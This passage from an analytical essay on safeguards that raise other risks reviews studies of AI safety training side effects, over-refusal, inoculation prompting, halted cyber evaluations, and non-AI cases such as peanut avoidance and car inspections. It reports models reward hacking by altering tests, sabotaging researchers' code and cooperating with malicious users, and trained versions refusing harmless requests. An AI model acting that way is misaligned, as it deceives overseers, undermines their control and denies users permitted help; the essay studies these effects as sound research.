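| Fairness | Bias recognition | Error rate in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Share of stereotyped statements it agrees with |
| Fairness | Bias query | Share of questions built on stereotypes it does not refuse |
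| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Distance from people's judgements about what should stay private |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Share of requests for private information it does not refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Share of replies that give a real person's email address under attack |

Meng and colleagues tested 32 models with safeguards trained into them. They made 18 by applying each of six safeguards to each of three small open models. These were two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a Gemma model with 2 billion. Two of the safeguards targeted harmful content, two bias and two privacy. Other research teams had already released the other 14 models. Each model took the six tests outside its target group, which makes 192 comparisons. The team excluded 26 in which the risk started close to zero and hardly moved, since a trivial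 change there can look enormous as a percentage, and kept the remaining 166.

For each comparison, they ran the model five times with the safeguard and five times without it, and calculated the relative change in the average score. For example, one privacy safeguard, NPO, trains a model to stop producing chosen pieces of text. In the smaller Llama model it raised the share of harmful instructions that the model did not refuse from 37.1 to 50.2 percent:

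(0.5020 − 0.3712) / 0.3712 ≈ 35.2 percent.

A change counted as a rise or a fall only if it was large compared with the variation between runs. The totals for the two sets of models are as follows.

| Models | Risk rose | Risk fell | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 made for the study | 42 | 37 | 18 | 97 |
| 14 released by other teams | 41 | 8 | 20 | 69 |
| All 32 | 83 | 45 | 38 | 166 |

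Of the 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1 percent) showed a clear side effect. Half of all comparisons showed a rise and 27 percent showed a fall. The paper also gives 73 as the number of comparisons for the released models, but only 69 fits that total.

Rascoff and Revesz had only examples to support their argument that side benefits are no rarer than side harms. The study counted both, though only for a narrow class of safeguards. Side benefits were almost as common as side harms among the 18 models made for the study, but among the released models, side harms were five times as common as side benefits. The released models differ from each other in size, training and origin, so the study can't show why side harms were so much more common among them.

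A reviewer labelling a whole safeguard needs the count by model. At least one side risk rose in 16 of the 18 models and in 13 of the 14. Tests by Meng and colleagues or by the teams that released the models found that all the safeguards also lowered their target risk. So at least 29 of the 32 are mixed changes by the definitions above. But all 32 add a safeguard, so a review rule based on direction would give them only ordinary checking.

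### The sign depends on the model and the method

The results from the three base models suggest that a reviewer cannot look up a known side effect for each type of safeguard. DPO, in the first row below, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Safeguard and its target | Side risk | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, harmful content | Privacy agreement | +28.3% | −8.9% | −3.3% |
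| NPO, privacy | Misuse | +35.2% | −12.4% | −15.5% |
| NPO, privacy | Bias agreement | −23.0% | +4.8% | +13.1% |

Privacy training with NPO made the smaller Llama obey more harmful instructions and agree with fewer stereotypes. It had the opposite effects on the other two models, so testing only the smaller Llama would have been misleading.

The effect also depends on the method. RMU, another way of making a model forget private data, lowered misuse in the smaller Llama by 8.4 percent, where NPO had raised it. In the Gemma model, Safe Unlearning, which targets harmful content, increased the share of unrefused requests for private information from 2.4 to 31.2 percent. DPO, which has the same target, lowered that share by a third. But the fall was only from 2.4 to 1.6 percent, so the researchers should have excluded it under their own rule for low starting points. Applied to the published scores,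 that rule excludes at least 13 comparisons across the 18 models rather than the 11 they report, though the difference is too small to affect the overall pattern.

Knowing what a safeguard targets helps a little in predicting whether other risks will rise or fall. In the 18 models, safeguards against bias produced 22 rises and 8 falls in other risks, while those against harmful content produced 9 rises and 17 falls. Privacy safeguards produced 11 rises and 12 falls. The effect between two risks also depends on which one the safeguard targets. Safeguards against bias raised a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons, but privacy safeguards raised a bias risk in only 5 of 15. A reviewer could use these figures to decide what to test first, but would still need to test the model that a company intends to change.

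One of the 18, DPO on the larger Llama, looks like a plain tightening change because it lowered all five side risks the researchers kept in the analysis. However, they did not count measures in the same group as the target, and refusing harmless questions belongs to the safety group. So the comparisons for DPO and Safe Unlearning, which both try to stop harmful answers, leave out the most obvious side effect, that the model might refuse too much.

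Whether a safeguard is labelled as raising another risk can also depend on the strength of the test. One of the released models is a version of Mistral trained by Safe Unlearning to avoid harmful content. It refused every direct request for private information, as the original model had. But under an attack that prompts a model to complete real people's email addresses, the share of correct addresses rose from 33.8 percent in the original model to 54.1 percent in the trained one. Agreement with stereotyped statements also rose, from 19.1 to 48.8 percent, although refusals of questions built on stereotypes had not changed. Someone who tested only direct questions would have found no side effect on either risk.

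### Other explanations, and the limits of the study

Any further training can disturb a model, so a rise in some risk might have nothing to do with the safeguard. To test this, Meng and colleagues took four of the cases in which a risk had risen and trained the same base models on school mathematics problems instead, for a matching amount of training. In two cases the mathematics training lowered the risk that the safeguard had raised. In the other two it raised the risk by 10.1 percent and 19.9 percent, compared with 35.7 percent and 56.3 percent for the safeguard. Perhaps a third of those two rises would therefore have followed from any training of that kind. Only four cases were tested, so some of the other 79 rises may also have come from further training in general and not from the safeguard itself.

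None of the 18 models lost more than 2.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so damage to their general ability does not explain much.

Chance does not explain many of these results either. If no safeguard had any side effect, about eight of the 166 tests would still look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, and the study found 128. But the five runs differ only in the random sampling of the model's replies, so they don't show whether training the same safeguard again would produce the same side effect. And because the scores vary so little between runs, very small changes pass the test. RMU raised the larger Llama's agreement with stereotypes from 41.5 to 42.4 percent, which counts as one of the 83 rises, just like the jump to 48.8 percent in the Mistral model. A reviewer who had set a minimum size for a change in advance might well ignore the smaller rise.

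Ranking side effects by percentage increase can also put them in the wrong order. In one released privacy model, the share of harmful instructions that got through rose by more than 200 percent, from 2.4 to 10.2 percent of the instructions. In a released model with a safeguard against bias, the share rose by only 62 percent, from 40.0 to 64.9 percent of the instructions. The second increase let through about three times as many additional harmful instructions. Meng and colleagues warn about this problem and publish the underlying scores.

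The main doubt is how far the results apply to commercial systems. The models were small, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The study also excluded filters that sit outside a model and block its inputs or outputs, so its results don't directly cover safeguards like the biology filter. Such a filter leaves the model unchanged, so it can't make the model memorise more email addresses, and its side effects come instead from refusing people.

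### Freezing part of the model

Meng and colleagues also looked for a cause and found a partial remedy. They worked with individual neurons, the small units inside a model whose activity researchers can read and alter.

The researchers first ranked neurons by how strongly each one affects a telltale word, such as "Sure" at the start of an answer to a harmful request. They did this separately for the target risk and the side risk, and kept the neurons that ranked high for both. Then they raised and lowered each neuron's activity. In some neurons, the same change lowered one risk and raised the other. In one case, they found 52 such neurons among roughly 131,000 in the smaller Llama model.

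The remedy is to hold the parameters attached to those neurons at their original values while training the safeguard. The rest of the model trains as usual until it meets the same standard on the target risk. Tests in five cases measured what happened to the side risk. Unbias is one of the two safeguards against bias.

| Model and safeguard | Side risk | Original model | With safeguard | With safeguard and freezing | Share of rise removed |
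|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 billion, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama 1 billion, NPO | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama 8 billion, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 79% |
| Gemma 2 billion, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |
| Llama 8 billion, NPO | Bias recognition | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |

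In every row, the frozen version has a lower side risk than the ordinary safeguard and meets the same standard on the target risk, which is close to what Wiener calls a risk-superior option. Compared with the original model, though, the first three rows are still mixed changes, because the side risk is higher than before. The results also give only one side risk for each frozen model, so freezing could have raised or lowered the other five.

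Some evidence suggests that these neurons contribute to the side effects. When the researchers restored the original activity of the selected neurons in a safeguarded model, the rise in the telltale word shrank by between 21.5 and 94.8 percent across the five cases. Doing the same to similar neurons chosen at random had almost no effect. The researchers present this as one possible pathway and do not claim it is the main one.

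### Agents that fix one failure at a time

A company that lets AI agents invent safeguards will get many more than Meng and colleagues tested, and each could have side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a retitled version of the study described at the start, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give enough detail to show which side effects they looked for.

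In the main experiments, five agents worked on one failure at a time, such as deception or revealing private information. An agent proposed a training method, a small open model was trained with it for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests of that failure. The score was how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. According to Chen and colleagues, the best methods closed 82 percent of the gap for deception, 67 percent for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests) and 26 percent for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

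In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues did not test whether fixing one failure made the other nine worse. They acknowledge that a method could have caused a different failure without the score showing it. They also say that mitigating one failure can worsen another, and cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani on consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer however a question is asked. This training can reinforce a bad tendency the model already has.

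The main experiments tested for losses in general ability and excluded any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. However, each test had only a few hundred questions, so a score usually had to drop by 11 to 13 points before a method was excluded. All ten reported methods passed, yet the instruction-following score fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall is within the margin of error. But if the methods had no real effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. So the methods probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

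#### Ten risks at once

Chen and colleagues also ran two larger experiments that did look for tradeoffs between failures. Twelve agents spent a week working on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve spent a week on one with 72 billion. An automated auditor held 548 difficult conversations with each new version of a model and rated it on ten risks. The researchers rejected any version that was significantly worse than the original on any of them.

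That check rejected only two of the 340 versions of the smaller model and none of the 227 versions of the larger one, but small losses were common. "Harmful uplift", meaning useful help with something dangerous, got worse most often, in 135 of the 340 versions and 51 of the 227. Many versions therefore count as mixed changes if a loss of any size qualifies, but almost none do if the loss has to be larger than the noise in the ratings.

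This seems to conflict with the results of Meng and colleagues, who found side harms almost everywhere. The choice of risks may explain part of the difference. Of the ten risks in the joint experiments, four concerned honesty (false claims, hidden uncertainty, deception and sycophancy), five concerned dangerous or abusive content (harmful uplift, harassment, sexual material, self-harm and risks to children), and one concerned users' emotional reliance on the model. Leaking private data and treating social groups unequally had no separate entries, although both were among the ten failures in the main experiments. Meng and colleagues looked specifically at effects that cross between safety, fairness and privacy. The agents in the joint experiments were also trying to reduce all ten risks at once, while each safeguard Meng and colleagues studied had a single target. The joint experiments show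 that an agent can often avoid a side harm if its score includes that harm. They don't show whether the methods from the main experiments have side harms, because nobody scored those methods on the other failures.

Chen and colleagues also used the joint approach on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, with the same kind of check that no failure got worse. Training on the best set closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The researchers note that these results cover only the ten failures they measured.

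### Refusing too much

The large tradeoff in the joint experiments was between lowering the ten risks as a group and keeping the model willing to help with harmless requests. The researchers rejected 73 versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of which had become too ready to refuse. They rejected 90 versions of the larger model, 84 of which had the same problem.

The rejected versions often looked much safer. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model closed 43.2 percent of the gap on harmful uplift, compared with 9.4 percent for the best version that passed, and it did better on nine of the ten risks. But its average rating for excessive refusal was 1.871, against 1.011 for the original, on a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusals) to 10 (flatly refusing a harmless request). A model could get that average by flatly refusing a harmless request in about one conversation in ten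 and refusing nothing without good reason in the rest. The version that passed scored 1.047, so it probably also refuses slightly more than the original.

Jailbreak scores alone can favor models that refuse too many harmless requests. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had teams of agents each improve one test score, then compared the methods that passed a check on excessive refusal with those that failed it. On one jailbreak test, the methods that failed had closed 80.1 percent of the gap, compared with 28.6 percent for those that passed. On another, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 percent. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests.

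#### When the refused user is a defender

In computer security, a model's refusal can raise the risk it is meant to lower. An analyst cleaning up after an attack may ask how malicious software works, or whether a known flaw can be exploited on a particular server. An attacker might ask the same thing in the same words. If the model refuses both, the attacker and the defender each lose some help. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the result is an offset if the attacks that follow hit the people the refusal was meant to protect, and a transfer if they hit somebody else.

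It is harder to establish how much harm wrongful refusals do than how often they happen. Researchers can count them by putting defensive questions to a model, as Meng and colleagues did with harmless questions in general. To estimate how many successful attacks result, they would also need to know how many defenders gave up, how many found the answer elsewhere and how many attacks a quick answer would have stopped. For now, the extra attacks can only be inferred. The benefit of refusing attackers is also an inference, because they too may find the answer elsewhere.

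AI laboratories now give some vetted users wider access to their models' security capabilities. This is the real-world version of exempting verified users from the biology filter, and it has the same two weaknesses. Accounts can be stolen, and some defenders, such as a small charity's only technician, cannot show the right credentials. A reviewer can infer from the announcement of such a scheme that the laboratory thinks refusals do some harm, but not how much.

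### A permissive instruction that may reduce misbehaviour

The safeguards discussed so far raise a risk. *Inoculation prompting*, by contrast, is a training technique that sounds like a relaxation of the rules but appears to make a model behave better.

The safeguard addresses a problem that begins with *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model asked to write a program might alter the tests so they always pass. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where the tricks would work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage the researchers' code.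 Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. It still hacked its reward in more than 99 percent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules in general. If its instructions allow reward hacking, it isn't breaking a rule when it does so, and it has less rule-breaking to generalise from.

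Whether telling a model that cheating is allowed relaxes or tightens precautions depends on the baseline, even though the wording is permissive. Suppose the model will learn to cheat anyway because nobody can find every flaw in the tasks. The instruction then leaves cheating about where it was and reduces the wider misbehaviour, so it tightens precautions against those two risks taken together. Suppose instead that the company could fix the tasks so that cheating is never rewarded, which MacDiarmid and colleagues found also prevents the wider misbehaviour. Compared with that fix, permitting cheating raises at least one risk and may lower none.

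*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the idea again. Misalignment rose in models that learned to reward hack without an inoculating instruction, but not in models that never learned to hack. Models that learned to hack with the instruction had about the same misalignment scores as those that never learned.

The same paper also tried delivering the message by training the model on invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model took up this belief. It expressed the belief much more often than the original model did, even when the researchers argued against it, and described its own cheating more favourably. But as the paper's full title states, this training did not inoculate the model against the wider misbehaviour. So a permissive message reduced the spread when given as an instruction during the task but not when learned beforehand as a belief, and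 a reviewer could not have predicted either result from the message itself.

The improvement may also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so that a model behaves well until a trigger appears. A February 2026 LessWrong post by Maxime Riché and a co-author argues that a related effect, which they call conditionalization, confounds the published results on inoculation prompting. The model learned to cheat under an instruction that permitted cheating, but testers usually examine it without one. If the model has merely tied its bad behaviour to that instruction, a user who writes something similar might bring the behaviour back.

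A reviewer could test for this by repeating the checks with permissive wording in the prompt, including wording that differs from the training instruction. If the wider misbehaviour stays low, the case for calling inoculation prompting a tightening change is much stronger. If it returns, the change is mixed, because it lowers the risk for ordinary users but raises it for people who stumble on the trigger or look for it.

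### A precaution that stops measurement

In a 31 August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations, starting in July. These evaluations test how well a model can attack computer systems, and the model might attack a real system instead of the practice one. Halting the tests removes that danger while the halt lasts.

It also stops the flow of results to the people responsible for judging how dangerous the model is, which is the loss of information described earlier. Suppose outside testers examine a model once a month. A dangerous new skill that appears at a random moment will go unnoticed for half a month on average. If testing stops for two months, a skill that appears during the gap will go unnoticed for a month on average.

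The halt is documented, but the claim that it made anyone less safe is an inference. The size of any effect depends on what else the company was doing. If it kept testing its models internally, it lost only the outside testers' findings. If it also held back new models until the tests resumed, a delay in finding a dangerous capability would have mattered little to the public. The added risk is greatest if the company kept training and releasing more capable models while the outside tests were suspended.

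If the information lost by halting the tests matters at all, both the halt and its reversal are mixed changes, since each lowers one risk and raises the other. A direction-based rule would still treat them very differently. An AI-generated finding in favour of the halt would get only ordinary checking, because stopping a hazardous activity looks like tightening. A finding in favour of resuming the tests would get extra human review, because it lifts a precaution.

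## Findings that a safeguard does not work

"This safeguard does not work" sounds like a reason to remove it. But people use those words for three different findings about how a safeguard affects its target risk:

- The safeguard is *weaker than believed*. It lowers the target risk, but by less than people thought.
- It has *no effect* on the target risk.
- It is *counterproductive*, which means that it raises the risk it was supposed to lower.

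In the biology example, the company believed that its filter cut misuse harm from 10 to 6. If a new study finds that misuse harm with the filter is 8, the filter is weaker than the company believed. If the study finds 10, the filter has no effect. If it finds 11, the filter is counterproductive, perhaps because attackers learn from refusals which questions are worth asking elsewhere.

The filter also raises the harm to clinicians from 1 to 3. Removing a weak filter changes the list from (8, 3) to (10, 1), a mixed change that leaves the total at 11. Removing a useless filter changes it from (10, 3) to (10, 1), and removing a counterproductive one changes it from (11, 3) to (10, 1). These last two are tightening changes, even though they remove a safeguard.

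The company could also replace the safeguard, add more of it, or stop the activity it was thought to make safe. The table shows how each response affects the target risk.

| Response | Weaker than believed | No effect | Counterproductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Rises | Unchanged | Falls |
| Replace it | Falls if the new safeguard is stronger | Falls if the new safeguard works at all | Falls unless the new safeguard is as bad |
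| Add more of it | Falls | Unchanged | Rises |
| Stop the activity | Falls | Falls | Falls |

If a safeguard does not work, stopping the activity it was meant to make safer gives up the activity's benefits, and may not reduce the risk if people carry on somewhere less safe. Dropping the safeguard saves money and ends its side effects, but leaves a hazard much greater than people had thought. The company running the activity still has to decide whether it can accept that hazard.

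### How much of a weak safeguard to use

When a safeguard turns out to be weaker than believed, the best response may be to use more of it or less. In a simple model of this choice, a hazard would do harm H if nobody acted, and a company can buy any amount x of a safeguard at a cost of c per unit. Each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining harm, so x units reduce the harm to H·e^(−θx), where e is about 2.718 and θ (theta) is the safeguard's effectiveness. Each unit removes 63 percent of the remaining harm if θ = 1 and 39 percent if θ = 0.5.

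The company wants to minimise the remaining harm plus the cost of the safeguard:

H·e^(−θx) + c·x

It should keep buying as long as a little more of the safeguard prevents more harm than it costs. At any amount x, a little more prevents harm at the rate θH·e^(−θx) and costs c. The best amount is where the two are equal:

θH·e^(−θx) = c, so x = ln(Hθ/c) / θ

If Hθ/c is less than 1, this formula gives a negative number and the best amount is zero, because even a small amount of the safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents. With c = 1, halving the effectiveness moves the best amount in opposite directions for a large hazard and a small one.

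| Harm at stake (H) | Effectiveness (θ) | Best amount (x) | Harm remaining | Harm plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 6.9 | 1 | 7.9 |
| 1000 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 2 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A weaker safeguard gives a reason to buy less, because each unit is less effective, and a reason to buy more, because more harm remains for the next unit to prevent. For the large hazard, if the company keeps its 6.9 units after the effectiveness halves, the remaining harm is about 32 instead of 1. One more unit would reduce harm by about 12 at a cost of 1, so it is well worth buying. For the small hazard, the company's 0.7 units leave harm of 1.4 after the same change, and one more unit would reduce it by only about 0.6 at a cost of 1, so it is not worth buying.

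The turning point is at Hθ/c = e, where the slope of the best amount with respect to effectiveness, (1 − ln(Hθ/c)) / θ², is zero. A small loss of effectiveness raises the best amount when Hθ/c is above e and lowers it when Hθ/c is below e. Halving the effectiveness is a larger change, and it raises the best amount only if Hθ/c was above 4 before the halving.

A finding that a safeguard is weaker than believed can therefore raise or lower the best amount of it, whereas in this model a finding that the hazard is smaller than believed never raises the best amount. To know whether to use more or less of the safeguard, a reviewer needs H and c, which a test of the safeguard does not measure. If each unit of the filter harms clinicians, c includes that harm as well as any money spent, and any change in the amount is a mixed change.

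The same table shows when the company should stop the activity. Suppose the activity is worth 10. With the best amount of the safeguard, the hazard costs 7.9 at full effectiveness, so the activity is worthwhile. At half effectiveness it costs 14.4, so the company should stop.

The model's weakest assumption is that every unit removes the same fraction of the remaining harm. Some attacks may get past a filter however many copies of it a company installs. Suppose a tenth of the harm in the large case comes from such attacks. The best amount at half effectiveness falls only from 12.4 to 12.2, but the remaining harm rises from 2 to 102. Adding more of the same safeguard can't reduce 100 of that, so the company needs a different safeguard or has to stop.

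### Gordon and Loeb on security spending

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, found a similar reversal in a model of a firm that protects information such as a customer list. In the model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and L is the potential loss multiplied by the chance of an attack, so the expected loss is vL. They asked how much the firm should spend as v rises.

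Whether a more vulnerable system warrants more spending depends on how spending lowers the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb considered two families of formulas, in which v is the chance of a breach with no added spending, and α and β describe how productive the spending is. In the first, spending z dollars lowers the chance to v/(αz + 1)^β, and the best level of spending never falls as v rises. In the second, spending z dollars lowers the chance to v^(αz + 1), and the best level of spending first rises and then falls. The second formula is the model above with H = vL, θ = −α ln v and c = 1. As v rises, the expected loss H grows, but each dollar removes a smaller share of it because θ falls.

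In one of their examples, L is $400,000 and α is 0.00001. The firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Under the formula, the most it should spend is about $47,000, when v is about 0.5. At v = 0.9, the firm should spend nothing even though it expects to lose $360,000.

Gordon and Loeb also showed that, for both families, the best spending is always less than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss. In the simpler model, the best amount for a given H is largest at the turning point, where Hθ/c = e. There x = 1/θ, so the cost c·x equals H/e, which is the same fraction.

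The case for giving up on a highly vulnerable system weakens quickly as the potential loss grows. If the loss in Gordon and Loeb's example were $400 million instead of $400,000, the firm should keep spending on protection unless v exceeded 0.999. They exclude catastrophic losses from their model because it assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes, and few people facing possible ruin do. Their result therefore gives little support for abandoning a weak safeguard against a disaster.

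### Keeping peanuts from infants

Delaying peanuts to prevent allergy went from "recommended" to "unsupported" to "harmful" in 15 years. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergy until age three. British officials had given similar advice two years earlier. In 2008 the Academy withdrew its advice because it found no convincing evidence that waiting protected children, but it did not tell parents to start feeding peanuts early.

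In the same year, Du Toit and colleagues compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain, where parents tended to avoid peanuts, with those in Israel, where infants commonly ate peanut snacks. They found peanut allergy in 1.85 percent of the British children and 0.17 percent of the Israeli children. This suggested that avoiding peanuts was counterproductive, but the two groups could have differed in other ways.

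The LEAP trial, which Du Toit and colleagues published in 2015, dealt with that problem by randomly assigning half of the infants to eat peanut regularly and half to avoid it. It enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. At age five, 17.2 percent of the avoidance group were allergic to peanuts, compared with 3.2 percent of the group assigned to eat them. Avoidance therefore led to about one extra allergy for every seven infants in the avoidance group.

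American guidelines changed in 2015 and went further in 2017. Using medical records from US paediatric practices, Gabryszewski, Hill and colleagues (2025) found that peanut allergy diagnoses in children up to three fell by more than 27 percent after the first change and by more than 40 percent after the second. They did not know what the infants had eaten, so a change in how doctors diagnose allergies could explain part of the fall. Early peanuts prevented 81 percent of cases in the trial, so for the new advice to account for a 40 percent fall, about half of the infants who would otherwise have become allergic must have started eating peanuts early because of it. In a survey of US paediatricians, only 29 percent said they followed the 2017 guidelines in full, although many more followed them in part. The new advice probably caused much of the fall, but perhaps not all of it.

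Letting infants eat peanuts lowered their risk of peanut allergy, which avoiding peanuts was meant to do, even though it sounds like lifting a precaution. It does not quite purely tighten precautions, because an infant who is already allergic may react to the first taste. The trial excluded infants who reacted strongly to a skin test, and the 2017 guidelines advise doctors to consider testing infants with severe eczema or egg allergy before they eat peanuts.

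The Academy was correct in 2008 that there was no good evidence that avoidance protects infants. But that finding is easily misread as saying that avoidance makes no difference, when for high-risk infants it greatly increased the risk. *The International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". The 2026 edition warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

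### Car safety inspections

Some American states require drivers to have a mechanic check their brakes, tyres and lights every year or two. New Jersey dropped this requirement in August 2010. In *It's No Accident*, Hoagland and Woolley (2018) used records of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2015 to see whether more people died because of car failure after the change.

Hoagland and Woolley studied New Jersey's repeal of car inspections. Neighbouring states were a poor match for New Jersey, so they compared it with a "synthetic New Jersey", a weighted average of states that had kept inspections. They chose the weights so that the average's record before the repeal resembled New Jersey's. For deaths from car failure, the weights were 41 percent Massachusetts, 32 percent Virginia and 26 percent Rhode Island. After the repeal, the real New Jersey did no worse than the synthetic one. They concluded that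 inspections were not an efficient use of public money.

By contrast, *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities*, a 2023 comparison of all 50 states between 1980 and 2015, estimated that states with inspections had 5.5 percent fewer road deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.4 to 10.6 percent.

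That central estimate is hard to reconcile with the crash records. In Hoagland and Woolley's data, car failure contributed to only 3 percent of fatal crashes, so inspections that prevented every one of those crashes would cut deaths by about 3 percent. Perhaps the police miss many mechanical faults, or faults mattered more in the 1980s. States with inspections may also be safer for reasons the study did not fully control for. The lower part of the study's interval fits the crash records much better.

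The study also describes a Norwegian experiment in which Fosser (1992) assigned more than 200,000 vehicles to yearly inspections, one inspection in three years, or none beyond the usual random checks. The groups had similar accident rates. In later Norwegian research, inspected cars had fewer defects and cars with fewer defects had fewer accidents, but inspections had no visible effect on accidents. One explanation is risk compensation, since people may drive more carefully when they know their brakes are poor.

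Texas ended safety inspections for non-commercial vehicles on 1 January 2025, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Vehicle Safety Inspection Program Changes Now in Effect* (2025). TxDOT's *Texas Motor Vehicle Traffic Crash Facts Calendar Year 2025* reports that road deaths fell from 4,159 in 2024 to 3,769 in 2025, even though people drove 1.8 percent more miles.

The repeal may still have done harm. TxDOT's *Crashes by Unit Contributing Factor* (2026) lists at most 77 vehicles in fatal crashes with a recorded defect in their brakes, tyres, lights, steering or trailer equipment, and 46 of those had defective or worn tyres. If the repeal had raised the number by half, from about 51 to 77, the extra 26 would not be noticeable in a total that fell by 390 for other reasons. Most of the effect may also be still to come, because a car that passed its yearly inspection in December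 2024 would not have needed another until the end of 2025.

Legislators have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence. In February 2026, the Missouri House voted 104 to 43 to end most inspections. According to KBIA's *Missouri car safety inspections could end as lawmakers take first step* (2026), supporters of the bill cited a 2015 report in which the Government Accountability Office concluded that inspections improve vehicle safety but that their effect is hard to determine from crash data. An opponent cited the 5.5 percent estimate. A New Jersey senator has introduced a bill to bring inspections back, according to The Lakewood Scoop's *New Jersey Could Reinstate Vehicle Safety Inspections Under Proposed Law*.

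### What to ask of a null result

A *null result* means that a study found no clear effect. The safeguard may do nothing, or the study may have been unable to detect its effect.

#### Could the study have found an effect?

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose 10 percent of attacks on an AI model succeed without a filter and 7 percent succeed with it. Testers who try 200 attacks on each version have only about a 19 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would need about 1,350 attacks on each version to raise that chance to 80 percent. Without a calculation of this kind, a reviewer who sees no significant difference can't tell whether the filter doesn't work or the test was too small to detect its effect.

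Hoagland and Woolley did not report one. In one of their checks, they treated each of the other states with inspections as if it had repealed them, and compared New Jersey's result with theirs. New Jersey was in the middle of the range. But the check could hardly have shown harm at the usual 5 percent threshold, because even if New Jersey had had the worst result, the probability of that happening by chance would have been about 6 percent. This holds whether there were 15 other states, as in the paper's text, or 16, as in its tables.

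#### Which effects does the interval rule out?

The confidence interval is usually more informative than the words "not significant". In Hoagland and Woolley's comparison of New Jersey with Pennsylvania alone, the figures imply that the share of deaths due to car failure changed by between −1.7 and +1.9 percentage points. That share is normally about 3 percent, so it could have risen by more than half. New Jersey had roughly 650 fatal crashes a year, so such a rise could mean about 12 more crashes caused by car failure each year.

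A comparison with five nearby states gives a much narrower interval, from −0.7 to +0.1 points, so any harm is probably small. Comparing New Jersey with Pennsylvania, Delaware and New York shows a significant fall in deaths from car failure after the repeal, which Hoagland and Woolley attribute to a poor choice of comparison states. Because the result depends so much on which states are compared, the true uncertainty is larger than any one interval suggests.

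The reviewer should then ask whether the interval rules out every effect large enough to matter. In the model above, a safeguard is worth having if its effectiveness exceeds c/H. When H = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so even a rough study may justify dropping the safeguard. When H = 1000, the threshold is 0.001, and a study would have to be extremely precise to show that the safeguard isn't worth keeping.

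Hoagland and Woolley estimate that car inspections cost motorists $24 to $55 per vehicle. The US government valued preventing a death at about $9 million in 2015, when there were about 135 road deaths per million registered vehicles. At those figures, the deaths prevented would alone justify the cost if inspections cut road deaths by roughly 2 to 4.5 percent. Counting injuries would lower that threshold. The 2023 study's interval, from 0.4 to 10.6 percent, includes effects too small to justify the cost and effects large enough to justify it. If car failure accounts for only 3 percent of fatal crashes, inspections would have to prevent most of those crashes to cut deaths by even 2 percent.

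#### Under what conditions did the safeguard fail?

LEAP tested infants at high risk of peanut allergy, so its figure of one extra allergy for every seven infants who avoided peanut doesn't apply to infants in general. Hoagland and Woolley studied fatal crashes over about five years, in a state that ended safety inspections but kept emissions tests. Drivers still had to take their cars in, so mechanics may have pointed out faults such as bald tyres.

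Whether an AI safeguard appears to work depends on how many attempts a test allows. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7 percent. A test that gave each attacker one try would then find that the safeguard stopped about 93 percent of them, while a test that gave each attacker ten would find that it stopped half. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their tries are not independent, but testers who allowed different numbers of tries could still honestly disagree about whether the safeguard works.

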